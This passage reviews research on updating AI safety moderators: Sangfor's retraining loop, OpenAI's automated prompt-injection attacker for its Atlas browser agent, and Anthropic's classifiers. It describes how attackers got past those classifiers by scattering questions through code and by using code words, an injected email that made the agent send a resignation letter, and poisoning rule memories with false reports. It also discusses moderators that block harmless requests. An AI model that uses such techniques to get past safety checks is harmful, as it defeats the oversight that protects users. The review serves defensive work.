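The repair uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The moderator produces eight outputs for each example in the accumulated data, and a fixed rule scores each output mainly on whether its label is correct. Training penalizes missed harms more than wrong flags and gives the most weight to examples the moderator still gets wrong. As in on-policy distillation, the moderator trains on its own outputs, but the signal comes from known labels instead of a teacher's probabilities.

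### Results of six rounds

| Threat, in order of training | F1 before its round (%) | F1 after its round (%) | F1 at v6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| Territorial-sovereignty misinformation | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling facilitation | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play framing | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
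| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

A round takes about 16 hours: 2 for the blue team, 5 to generate the data, 3 to check and rebalance it, and 6 to train on eight H100 GPUs. The repair step adds about 8 hours. That is still less than the 40 to 90 hours of manual work it replaced. Under the manual process, the team could handle only three or four new threats a month. The new times don't seem to include release review, which Ming and colleagues say is one of the things that now limit the pace.

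Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new threats to add, and SESG handled 14 of them. It failed on an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor, and the blue team took over after two failures. Attackers can exploit this weakness by choosing such a language.

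The loop also handles only single requests or single request-reply pairs, because nearly all of Sangfor's customer traffic has that form. It does not cover attacks that approach a forbidden subject gradually over several turns.

In a laboratory rerun of all six rounds, the method also worked on three other base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before the updates, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% on gambling, below the 52.4% of Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter model, so its larger size did not make up for the lack of examples of the new harm. After the updates, all four models scored between 98% and 99%.

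### Weak points in the evidence

Sangfor employees and university researchers wrote the paper, and nobody independent has checked the production record. The test sets are public, but the paper gives detailed results for only six of the 15 threats. For the other eight that SESG handled, "closed" means that the moderator met Sangfor's own release rule.

The scores in the table may also be somewhat too high. Ming and colleagues say the repaired classical-Chinese version passed the 95% release threshold with 96.65%, which is also its reported test score. The release decision and the final evaluation therefore seem to use the same examples. If so, no released version could have scored below 95% on the threat it was meant to address.

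The repair step may make the moderator worse at handling unfamiliar attacks, and the release rule can't detect this because it compares results only on the new threat and earlier ones. In the role-play round, repair raised F1 on role-play from 93.46% to 98.44% and on the four earlier threats by 1.4 to 2.7 points. But F1 on mathematical-symbolic obfuscation, which the moderator hadn't trained on yet, fell from 73.19% to 68.67%. One drop doesn't prove that repair has this effect in general, but it is a reason to keep some attack families out of training and test the moderator on them each time.

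Ming and colleagues don't report how often the moderator wrongly flags ordinary live traffic. The 1.50% false positive rate for gambling comes from a test set of difficult cases, so it isn't a reliable estimate for everyday requests. An operator deciding whether to copy SESG would need the live figure.

### Rapid Response, the forerunner

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had already proposed SESG's central idea of building a defence from a few observed attacks. They argued that developers can't make a system that resists every jailbreak, so developers should detect new ones quickly and block the whole class each belongs to. They tested this only on a benchmark.

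The benchmark contains six attack strategies, including ciphers, role-changing instructions and conversations that escalate over several turns. The defence starts from as few as one successful example of each. A 70-billion-parameter language model summarises each strategy and writes variants that pursue other harmful goals, with up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The moderator, the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 2, then trains on these variants and on harmless user queries.

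With one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code after training on the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes. On average, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time with no variants and 1.3% with the maximum number. Using a more capable writing model helped less consistently than adding variants.

The harmless queries came from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They included no systematic set of harmless requests in the same disguises, so the low refusal rate doesn't show whether the moderator had learned to flag every cipher. SESG's harmless look-alikes address this problem. SESG also covers new harms, while the 2024 benchmark tests new ways of asking for known harms.

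Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify successful jailbreaks after the fact, which is often the hardest part. They also warn that rapid response suits low-stakes failures best, since a fix that arrives 16 hours later is too late if a single answer could cause serious harm.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the closest thing to self-adversarial evolution in a released product. The agent in the Atlas browser reads web pages and emails and acts on the user's behalf, and OpenAI protects it by training the agent itself.

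OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker that finds prompt injections that work against its browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

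In one attack it found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and by December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and it can add techniques seen in real attacks to the loop.

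OpenAI doesn't disclose attack success rates before or after the update, the update's effect on ordinary tasks, or how often it releases new versions. The account shows that a company can run this kind of loop and ship the result, but not how well the loop works.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic publishes more figures, and its system does include separate moderators, called constitutional classifiers. It trains them on synthetic examples written from a "constitution", a content policy which here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said it expected new jailbreaks and planned to detect them and keep improving its defences.

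*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of such improvements. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had found two weaknesses in an earlier version that judged requests and replies separately. They could scatter a harmful question through computer code and have the assistant put it back together. They could also have the assistant use innocent code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A moderator that sees only the reply can't decode those words, so Anthropic replaced the separate request check with a moderator that reads each reply together with its request. Training the old design on new examples might not have fixed the problem.

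The moderator that read both sides of the conversation cost more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper one in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger moderator.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found / attempts | Share of live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
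| Separate request and reply moderators | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One moderator reading both | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050 |

The final version has the lowest rate of successful attacks, with one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the previous version's rate would have produced only 1.7 in the same number of attempts. The final version's main advantage is its cost, which is about an eighth of the previous version's.

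Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a moderator scores real traffic but doesn't block anything. Anthropic's summary calls this an 87% drop from the first published system's 0.38%, but the two versions just before the new one refused less.

In a small test of distillation, Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe on a stronger moderator's probabilities, and found that plain labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. This fits the earlier argument that a moderator without a written rationale has less to gain from a teacher. Cunningham and colleagues list automated red-teaming and training data closer to live traffic as future work, so the published system isn't a self-adversarial loop.

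Anthropic has also described updates to the classifiers on its Fable 5 model. To reduce wrong refusals in biology, it rewrote its rules to describe the allowed harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, and says this version blocks many fewer harmless ones.

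Another update dealt with a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls, and it brought the model back on 1 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic says a new classifier blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This is the company's own figure for the attack it was trying to fix, and new variants could get through more often.

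Such fixes can also affect ordinary users. In June, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined another group of Fable 5 classifiers for new threats.

### Whether anyone combines the two methods

There appears to be no public description of a deployed moderator that combines online policy distillation with self-adversarial evolution. SESG runs in production but uses neither method. Its teacher writes justifications for prepared examples, and its generator imitates known failures without learning to beat the moderator. The distillation in *SingGuard* took place before release, and Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN-Guard only in the laboratory. A combined system may still exist, because companies publish little about their safeguards and a literature search could have missed a published description.

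## Updating rules and memory instead of weights

Retraining a moderator takes most of a day even in Sangfor's largely automated system, and it requires thousands of examples. The operator can instead leave the weights alone and change the text that the moderator consults when it judges a request. That text may be a list of written rules or a memory, which is a store of past cases and lessons that software searches for entries similar to the current request. In the earlier notation, the output policy becomes

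π_θ(y | x, P, M(x))

where M(x) is the set of memory entries retrieved for content x. The operator edits the content policy P or the memory and keeps the weights θ fixed.

An edit to the rules or memory takes effect on the next request. A reviewer can read the new entry and delete it if it does harm, whereas the effect of one bad training example is hard to remove from a model's weights. A few reports are enough to write a rule, and the rule may still be useful after the operator switches to a different model. The evidence that this works comes from benchmarks and small demonstrations, not from moderation models running on live traffic.

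### How LiSA turns reports into rules

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a system for operators who receive only occasional reports of wrong verdicts, some of them mistaken. The moderator is a small general-purpose language model that decides whether an action, such as passing on personal information, is acceptable. LiSA works in five steps:

1. During the day, the moderator judges requests, and the system saves the mistakes that users report, along with the verdict they say was right.
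2. At the end of the day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as a conference schedule.
3. Software merges rules with similar meanings and adds up the reports for and against each one.
4. Software also groups similar past cases. If a group contains both verdicts, it writes narrow rules that list the details separating them. In one group, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not that he had attended a fringe group's event.
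5. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves up to two broad rules and two narrow ones, and drops any broad rule with too little support. The moderator decides which of the remaining rules apply and then gives its verdict. If no rules remain, it judges the request without them.

To decide whether a broad rule has enough support, LiSA treats the rule's accuracy as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, the confidence score is

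Conf = Q₀.₀₅(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

The score is the 5% quantile of a beta distribution, so under these assumptions the rule's accuracy has a 95% chance of being above it. LiSA uses the rule only if the score is at least 0.55. When no reports contradict the rule, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Observed accuracy | Confidence score | Used? |
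|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.224 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.607 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.479 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.571 | Yes |
| 170 | 2 | 99% | 0.964 | Yes |

LiSA's gate accepts a rule only after five reports, whereas a gate based on observed accuracy would accept it after one. A single contradiction suspends a rule that has only just passed. Narrow rules are exempt from the gate because they exist only where reports conflict, and the gate would remove many of them.

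The gate is easier to pass than the table suggests, because LiSA counts every report from the day a rule is written as initial support for it if the correct verdict matches, whatever the report was about. If users report eight mistakes in a day and the right verdict was "refuse" each time, every "refuse" rule written that evening starts with a score of 0.72, which passes the gate before the moderator has used the rule on any new request.

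### LiSA's results with clean and noisy reports

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. After each day, they gave the system the correct verdicts for the requests it got wrong. They then tested it on separate requests. In the noise test, they flipped 10% or 20% of the reported verdicts at random. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse", on the last day.

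| Method | No wrong reports (%) | 10% wrong (%) | 20% wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Checklist built from past mistakes | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Similar past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Broad rules only | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

Broad rules did better than stored cases when all the reports were right, but lost that advantage at 20% noise. A wrong report stored as a case affects only similar requests, while a wrong broad rule can affect many others.

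When the reports were clean, most of LiSA's advantage came from the narrow rules. Removing them lowered the score to 93.1%, while removing the gate lowered it only to 95.9%. The gate mattered much more when 20% of the reports were wrong. LiSA then scored 85.4% without it and 88.3% with a gate based on observed accuracy.

The quality of the rules also depends on the model that writes them. When the small moderator model also wrote the rules, the score was 91.5%. Using a larger model to write them is a little like distillation, except that the knowledge is stored in text instead of weights.

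The simulation was easier than real deployment because the system learned about every mistake it made. Real users would report only some mistakes, and probably few successful attacks. Errors in their reports are also unlikely to be random, because many users may misunderstand the same rule. The privacy tests suit written rules particularly well, since the difficulty is often knowing what is acceptable in a given setting. These tests don't show whether LiSA could help with a jailbreak that the moderator can't read.

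### Covering variants of an attack

Like stored attacks, written rules may miss variants. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) measured how broadly automatically written rules apply. In the paper's system, the Self-Improving Safety Framework, GPT-4o checks each of the assistant's responses before the user sees it. If a response is harmful, the system blocks it, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule against similar requests in about two seconds. The rule is either a text pattern or a reference example with a similarity threshold.

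The system wrote 159 rules while processing 260 harmful requests. Slater then froze the rules and tried another 260 requests. The rules alone stopped 178 of them (68.5%), and GPT-4o caught 81 of the other 82. This left an overall attack success rate of 0.38%, but Slater acknowledges that the rate would have stayed low without any rules. The rules mainly save time and money, because checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, compared with about a second for GPT-4o.

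The test requests were undisguised, so the rules would probably stop fewer jailbreaks. Blocking more requests also came with more false positives. In separate runs on all 520 requests, text patterns alone blocked 279 and flagged 5% of harmless requests, while similarity rules alone blocked 36 and flagged no harmless ones. One pattern matched phrases like "avoid detection", which could catch many harmful requests but also a question about how octopuses avoid detection by predators.

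A system can give stored attacks to a model to interpret, instead of matching requests against them directly. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSafety, which does this with a 3-billion-parameter defender model. The defender retrieves the two most similar past attacks and writes a short safety prefix for the current request. The system can add the prefix to the request before the assistant reads it, or use the prefix to decide whether to block the request, in which case the defender acts as a moderator.

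EvoSafety's attacker also has an external store, a library of skills that each pair a script for rewriting requests with a written explanation. It could use new skills without retraining. Its attacks on five assistants succeeded 84.6% of the time on average with these new skills, compared with 92.8% with skills it had trained on.

Adding entries to the defender's memory had a smaller effect. With prefixes added to requests, average attack success across three kinds of attack and three assistants fell from 11.6% to 9.2%. In blocking mode, recall on an unfamiliar attack method rose from 98–99% to almost 100%. It is unclear from the description of this test whether some of the added attacks were also test prompts, so part of the gain could have come from looking up the answer.

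Training produced a larger gain. After Zhang and colleagues trained the defender further on skills taken from new attack methods, the success rate of those methods against Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, fell from 12.54% to 2.31%. Expanding the memory afterwards lowered it only to 1.73%. They didn't try memory alone on these methods, so we don't know how much it could have lowered the rate without the training. But the result fits the earlier argument that new disguises often require a change in the weights.

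### Finding the right entry as memory grows

A good search index can keep a large memory from slowing the moderator down much. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a moderator from Apple with 149 million parameters that reads labelled examples similar to each request. In a music app, for instance, an example could help it recognise "I Deserve to Bleed" as a song title and not a sign of self-harm. In speed tests at 300 requests a second, with collections of roughly 1 million to 100 million entries, 99% of searches took less than 2 milliseconds, and the whole check took less than 6 milliseconds.

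Misleading matches are a bigger problem. A search for the harmless sentence "I don't like the black color" may return a racist sentence with similar wording. On one hate-speech dataset, 71% of retrieved examples had the opposite label from the request. Guo and colleagues found that training a 395-million-parameter version to use retrieved examples lowered its F1 on that dataset from 52.8% to 47.1%. Including deliberately misleading examples in training brought F1 back up to 51.6%.

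Across six datasets, average F1 was 55.7% without retrieval, 56.3% with ordinary retrieval training and 60.0% when the training also included misleading examples. The small student, distilled from the larger version, scored 59.2%. The main benefit for a small moderator came from learning to handle misleading examples, which requires training.

Guo and colleagues plan to add entries from user feedback and synthetic examples after release, while also gradually updating the student's weights. They haven't tested how ADRAG performs as entries accumulate. With both models fixed, the student averaged an F1 of 84.9% on eight benchmarks from outside its training data, compared with 86.2% for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter moderator.

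LiSA limits the problem by merging similar rules every day and showing the moderator at most four rules. The moderator still has to explain which rules apply before it gives a verdict, so it takes longer than one that outputs a single label.

### Conflicting rules and false positives

Rules can also contradict each other. In the Self-Improving Safety Framework, a rule that blocks a request overrides any other rule. This is simple, but an overly broad blocking rule can cause false positives that no later "allow" rule can correct.

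Placing the framework behind another moderator has the same drawback. Slater ran it after Llama Guard 4, a fixed moderator from Meta that missed 41 of 520 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 224 of 520 harmless ones. The framework caught all 41 missed requests, 36 through GPT-4o and 5 through its rules, so the combined attack success rate was zero. But Llama Guard's false positive rate of 43.08% remained, because the framework never received the requests that Llama Guard had blocked. Slater didn't measure the combined false positive rate, which could be higher.

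To correct false positives, an operator needs entries that can lead the moderator to allow a request. LiSA has these, and it can require more evidence for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules. When narrow rules conflict, the moderator receives both, with the number of reports behind each, and chooses the one that fits better. This is more flexible than always blocking, but the moderator may choose wrongly. Kim and colleagues also haven't shown that separate evidence thresholds give an operator reliable control over false positives and false negatives.

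EvoSafety's memory contains only attacks, so a harmless role-play request may retrieve two role-play jailbreaks and no examples of harmless role-play. In blocking mode, EvoSafety let through 99.5% to 100% of harmless inputs, but these were school mathematics problems and exam questions, so the test doesn't show how it treats harmless requests that look like attacks.

### Errors in the memory itself

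Written memory can store mistakes as easily as useful lessons. LiSA's gate protects against occasional random errors, but five matching false reports can be enough for it to accept a rule, so the gate is vulnerable to deliberate poisoning.

ADRAG's admission rule is stricter. An example enters the knowledge base only if it has a minimum number of labels, from people or grader models, and all of them agree. In the earlier review queue of 10,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, a 5% labelling error rate made 84% of the "harmful" labels wrong. If three independent reviewers with that error rate had to agree, the knowledge base would gain about 86 correctly labelled attacks and only one harmless request labelled as harmful. About 14% of all requests would stay out because the reviewers disagreed. Real reviewers may misunderstand a request in the same way, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

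When the memory contains programs instead of text, a bad entry can also create a security hole. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, which writes short Python programs to check an AI agent's planned actions. It saves these guardrail tools and combines new ones with similar old ones. A carelessly written tool might, for example, insert text from a request into a system command, letting an attacker run code on the operator's computer.

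More than 20% of the tools written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o had security vulnerabilities before auditing. Among the tools GPT-4o wrote for internet-connected devices, 50% did. EVOLVE reuses its tools often, so one faulty tool can affect many later checks.

EVOLVE runs each tool in a sandbox, has a separate language-model agent audit the code and the results, and sends tools that fail back for repair. Auditing reduced the share of vulnerable tools from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tools, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tools.

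That is a large improvement, but a language model also judged which tools were vulnerable, so it may have missed the same flaws as the auditor. The figures measure only security flaws in the code. A secure program can still block the wrong requests, so an operator would need to test its verdicts separately, as it would for a written rule.

### Choosing between an edit and a weight update

The best choice depends on why the moderator failed.

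| | Written rule | Stored example | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | New harms and local exceptions | Names, titles and close copies of known attacks | Disguises that the model can't read |
| Time to make the change | Minutes | Minutes | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor |
| Evidence needed | A clear description or a few reports | A case with a reliable label | Thousands of examples, which software can generate |
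| Main weakness | The rule may be too broad, or the model may ignore it | Variants get through, and searches return misleading matches | Training can damage earlier skills |
| How to undo it | Delete the rule | Delete the example | Return to the previous version |

A general-purpose model can usually make some use of a written rule, but a small classifier that outputs only a label may need training before it can use rules or examples. Until then, its operator can add a filter that checks inputs for text patterns before they reach the classifier, though this produces more false positives.

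The two approaches also work well in sequence. In the earlier example of an attack with 100 requests a day, about 100 get through during a 24-hour weight update. If the operator adds a memory entry after one hour and it stops 68.5% of later attempts, as Slater's rules did with plain requests, only about 34 get through. An entry against a disguised attack would probably stop fewer, but even partial protection is useful while the new version trains.

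The operator can then use the reports behind the entry to build training data, including harmless requests that the entry wrongly blocked. Before release, the operator should test the new version with the entry switched off, because the entry could catch the attack even if the model hasn't learned to. If the new version catches the attack without the entry, the operator can delete the entry, which keeps the memory small and removes a source of false positives. Rules specific to one customer should usually stay in the memory, because training them into shared weights would apply them to every customer.

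## Forgetting, drift and feedback loops

Updating a moderator's weights to counter an attack can change its verdicts on unrelated requests. The traffic and the content policy also change between updates, partly in reaction to the moderator. Drift is any such change over time in the traffic, the meaning of the labels or the moderator's behaviour, and retraining repairs only some of it.

### What changes after release

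Traffic drifts when people start sending different kinds of messages. In the weeks before an election, an assistant may receive thousands of questions about ballots and voter fraud, most of them harmless but worded much like misinformation. The moderator then makes more mistakes, even though neither it nor its rules have changed. Retraining it on correctly labelled examples of the new traffic can fix this.

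The meaning of a label drifts when the content policy changes. Suppose an operator used to allow questions about sports betting but forbids them after a bank becomes a customer. If the training data holds 300 near-identical betting questions labelled safe and an update adds 100 labelled unsafe, cross-entropy is lowest when the moderator gives "unsafe" a probability of 25%, so the moderator would still allow them. Retraining works only if the operator first relabels or deletes the old examples. If the moderator can follow written rules, editing the content policy may be enough.

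The model drifts when an update changes its verdicts on inputs whose correct labels haven't changed. Ming and colleagues scored every version of Sangfor's moderator on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which has fixed examples and labels. F1 fell from 77.8% to 73.8% in the gambling round, then recovered to 77.0% in the next round. Sangfor's release rule didn't cover this drop. Retraining caused the drop, and more retraining helps only if the data covers the affected requests. Going back to the previous version is quicker but loses what the model learned from the update.

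### How training erases earlier skills

Training adjusts the moderator's weights to lower the loss on the current examples, but the moderator uses the same weights to detect older attacks. If the training data contains no older attacks, the loss doesn't rise when the moderator gets worse at detecting them.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured this in a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on chemistry questions, calls to software tools or medical questions, then retested it on six benchmarks of general ability. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the average over the six benchmarks.

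| Training method (%) | Chemistry | Older | Tool calls | Older | Medicine | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then distillation on ordinary prompts | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

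Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the chemistry score but lowered the average on the older benchmarks by 12 points. More than half of that loss came from a single instruction-following benchmark, where the score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%. A moderator that reads its rules at run time depends on this skill, so updating it against one attack could make it worse at applying every rule. However, none of these models was a moderator, and a moderator needs to retain a narrower range of skills.

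### Replay, ordinary prompts, adapters and full retraining

Replay mixes saved older examples into the new training data. It is simple, but the team has to decide which examples to keep. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, propose a way to choose for image classifiers that face one new type of attack after another. They make several altered copies of each image and count how often the classifier gives the most common answer:

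uncertainty = 1 − (copies with the most common answer / all copies)

If nine of ten altered copies of an image get the same answer, the uncertainty is 0.1. Images with low uncertainty are treated as typical of their class and those with high uncertainty as close to the boundary, and the method is meant to replay both kinds. For a text moderator, paraphrases could replace the altered images, although nobody seems to have tested this. An attack that the moderator confidently misses would also get a low uncertainty score and look like a typical harmless request, so the saved examples still need reliable labels.

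A loss term on ordinary prompts works without any saved attacks. The team runs the old and new versions on everyday requests and penalizes the difference:

L = L_new + μ · mean over ordinary prompts of D(old ‖ new)

where L_new is the loss on the new examples and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If the old version gives "unsafe" a probability of 2% for a harmless recipe request and the new version gives 20%, the penalty for that request is about 0.15 nats. The nearest evidence is the third row of the table, where the distillation on ordinary prompts came after fine-tuning instead of during it. It recovered 56% of the lost points for chemistry, 81% for tool calls and 45% for medicine. Wang and colleagues include a similar term that keeps each new image classifier close to the previous one. The drawback is that the penalty also preserves the old version's mistakes on those prompts, including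 its false positives.

Small adapters limit how much training can change a model. For a weight matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 32,768 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 4.2 million in the matrix. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Biderman and colleagues in which models that learned to write code forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. An adapter may also learn less. Ming and colleagues attribute AdaptiveGuard's lower final scores on Sangfor's threats partly to the shallower fit of its LoRA updates. And if every update trains the same adapter, training on later attacks can overwrite what the adapter learned about earlier ones. AdaptiveGuard's sequential test can't rule this out, because it didn't include retesting on the earlier techniques.

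Retraining from the base model on all retained data is the only one of these remedies with evidence from a production moderator. Sangfor's moderator scored above 95% on classical Chinese in every version after it learned that attack, and its average over six general benchmarks rose from 85.3% to 86.8% between v0 and v6. Ming and colleagues didn't compare this with continuing from the previous weights, so it isn't clear how much of the result is due to retraining from the base model.

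Retraining on everything takes more compute as the data grows. Sangfor keeps 50% to 70% of each batch of 4,000 examples. With one batch per threat and 15 new threats every two months, that would add 180,000 to 252,000 examples in a year, about as many as the 200,000 records used to build v0. Retraining on everything also brings back any labels that a change in content policy has made wrong.

### Why on-policy updates forget less

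In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, with fine-tuning on fixed answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool calls, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and no term in the loss kept the model close to its starting point. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of new skill.

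Scores on older tasks hardly moved when reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain in the new skill came with a large loss on older tasks.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the new model's outputs on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. This is a reason not to rely on small weight changes alone to prevent forgetting.

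The image experiment shows why the two methods differ. The model had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so many answers were correct. In an invented example, the original model sees a picture of a 4 and gives 50% to "4", 20% to "8", 10% to "2" and 20% to odd digits. Training that only rewards correct answers can keep the even digits in proportion, at 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The divergence of the new model from the old one, D(new ‖ old), is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Fine-tuning on a dataset that labels every even digit "2" gives an equally accurate model, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

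Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less than fine-tuning because it penalizes wrong answers, and that doesn't seem to be the reason. A method that sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones did about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that penalized wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the image model on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on how far the outputs moved from the original ones, and training on the model's own answers is a convenient way to keep that distance small.

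This is useful for a moderator that writes a rationale. The team can sample several rationales for each new attack, keep those that reach the correct verdict and train on them. A moderator that outputs only a label benefits much less, because each request has one correct label and every method that learns it ends up with nearly the same output on that request. The methods could still have different effects on other requests, but the experiments don't cover this case.

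On-policy self-distillation (the last row of the earlier table) applies the same idea without a reward. It works like CLaaS, except that the teacher gets a worked example of the task instead of feedback on the student's attempt. In a longer test, a model trained this way learned all three tasks in turn and kept its earlier skills, while a fine-tuned model lost each skill as it learned the next.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times the training time. It also needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it beat fine-tuning by seven points at 14 billion parameters and by four at 7 billion, but did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion. Sangfor's moderator has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it would probably need a larger, separate teacher.

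Uemura and Suzuki offer a theoretical explanation. They treat reasoning as a path through a graph, with many routine steps and a few essential ones. The teacher's hint marks only the essential steps, so self-distillation changes the model only at those steps. Fine-tuning on a complete path changes every step along it, including routine steps that other tasks share. Their proof relies on the assumption, which they accept is strong, that related tasks never conflict over an essential step. The explanation is also somewhat at odds with *RL's Razor*, which found that the apparently sparse weight changes in reinforcement learning came from rounding in a low-precision number format. Both papers may still be right, since they study different training methods and Uemura and Suzuki's model is far simpler than a real network.

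All of this evidence on on-policy training comes from the laboratory, and none of it from a moderator.

### Wrong blocks that nobody reviews

Preventing forgetting doesn't help if the training data is already skewed. In a feedback loop, the moderator's decisions shape the data for its own later training. False positives can persist this way:

1. The moderator blocks a harmless request.
2. The assistant never answers, so there is no response to check and no conversation for the user to rate.
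3. The operator searches the traffic that got through for missed attacks, and rarely reads what the moderator blocked.
4. The next update adds the missed attacks to the training data, but not the harmless request.
5. The new version still blocks requests like it, and may block more of them.

Sangfor's process has some of this bias, because every round in the published series began with a threat that the moderator had let through. The role-play round also reduced false positives on role-play, from 66.9% for v0 to 1.7%, because the training data included harmless role-play. But over-blocking on a topic would never start a round by itself.

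The remedy is to review a random sample of blocked requests. In the running example, the moderator blocks 5,895 requests a day, and 4,995 of them are harmless. If reviewers read 400 of these at random, they should find about 339 harmless ones, which is enough to estimate the false positive rate as 0.50%, give or take 0.02 points. Searching for missed attacks takes far more work, since a random audit of passed traffic can take about 30,000 reviews to find a single case of a rare attack. The team should mix some passed requests into the sample and hide the verdicts, because reviewers who know that the moderator blocked a request may tend to agree.

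### A gradual rise in over-blocking

Small increases in false positives can add up before anyone notices. In an invented case, a moderator starts with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and each fortnightly update adds 0.1 percentage points. After a year, or 26 updates, the rate is 3.1%, and the moderator blocks 26,000 more of every million harmless requests than at the start. In the running example, with recall still at 90%, precision falls from 15% to under 3%.

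A test before each release could easily miss this. An increase of 0.1 points adds one false flag per 1,000 harmless test requests, and less than half a flag in the 399 harmless cases of Sangfor's gambling test. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, F1 falls only from 94.5% to 93.2% over the year.

The errors could be missed attacks or wrong flags, but several common choices make over-blocking more likely. Updates usually respond to missed attacks, and training may penalize a miss more than a wrong flag, as Sangfor's repair step does. Over-blocking also rose in the *AgentPolicyForge* experiment, despite its balanced training data.

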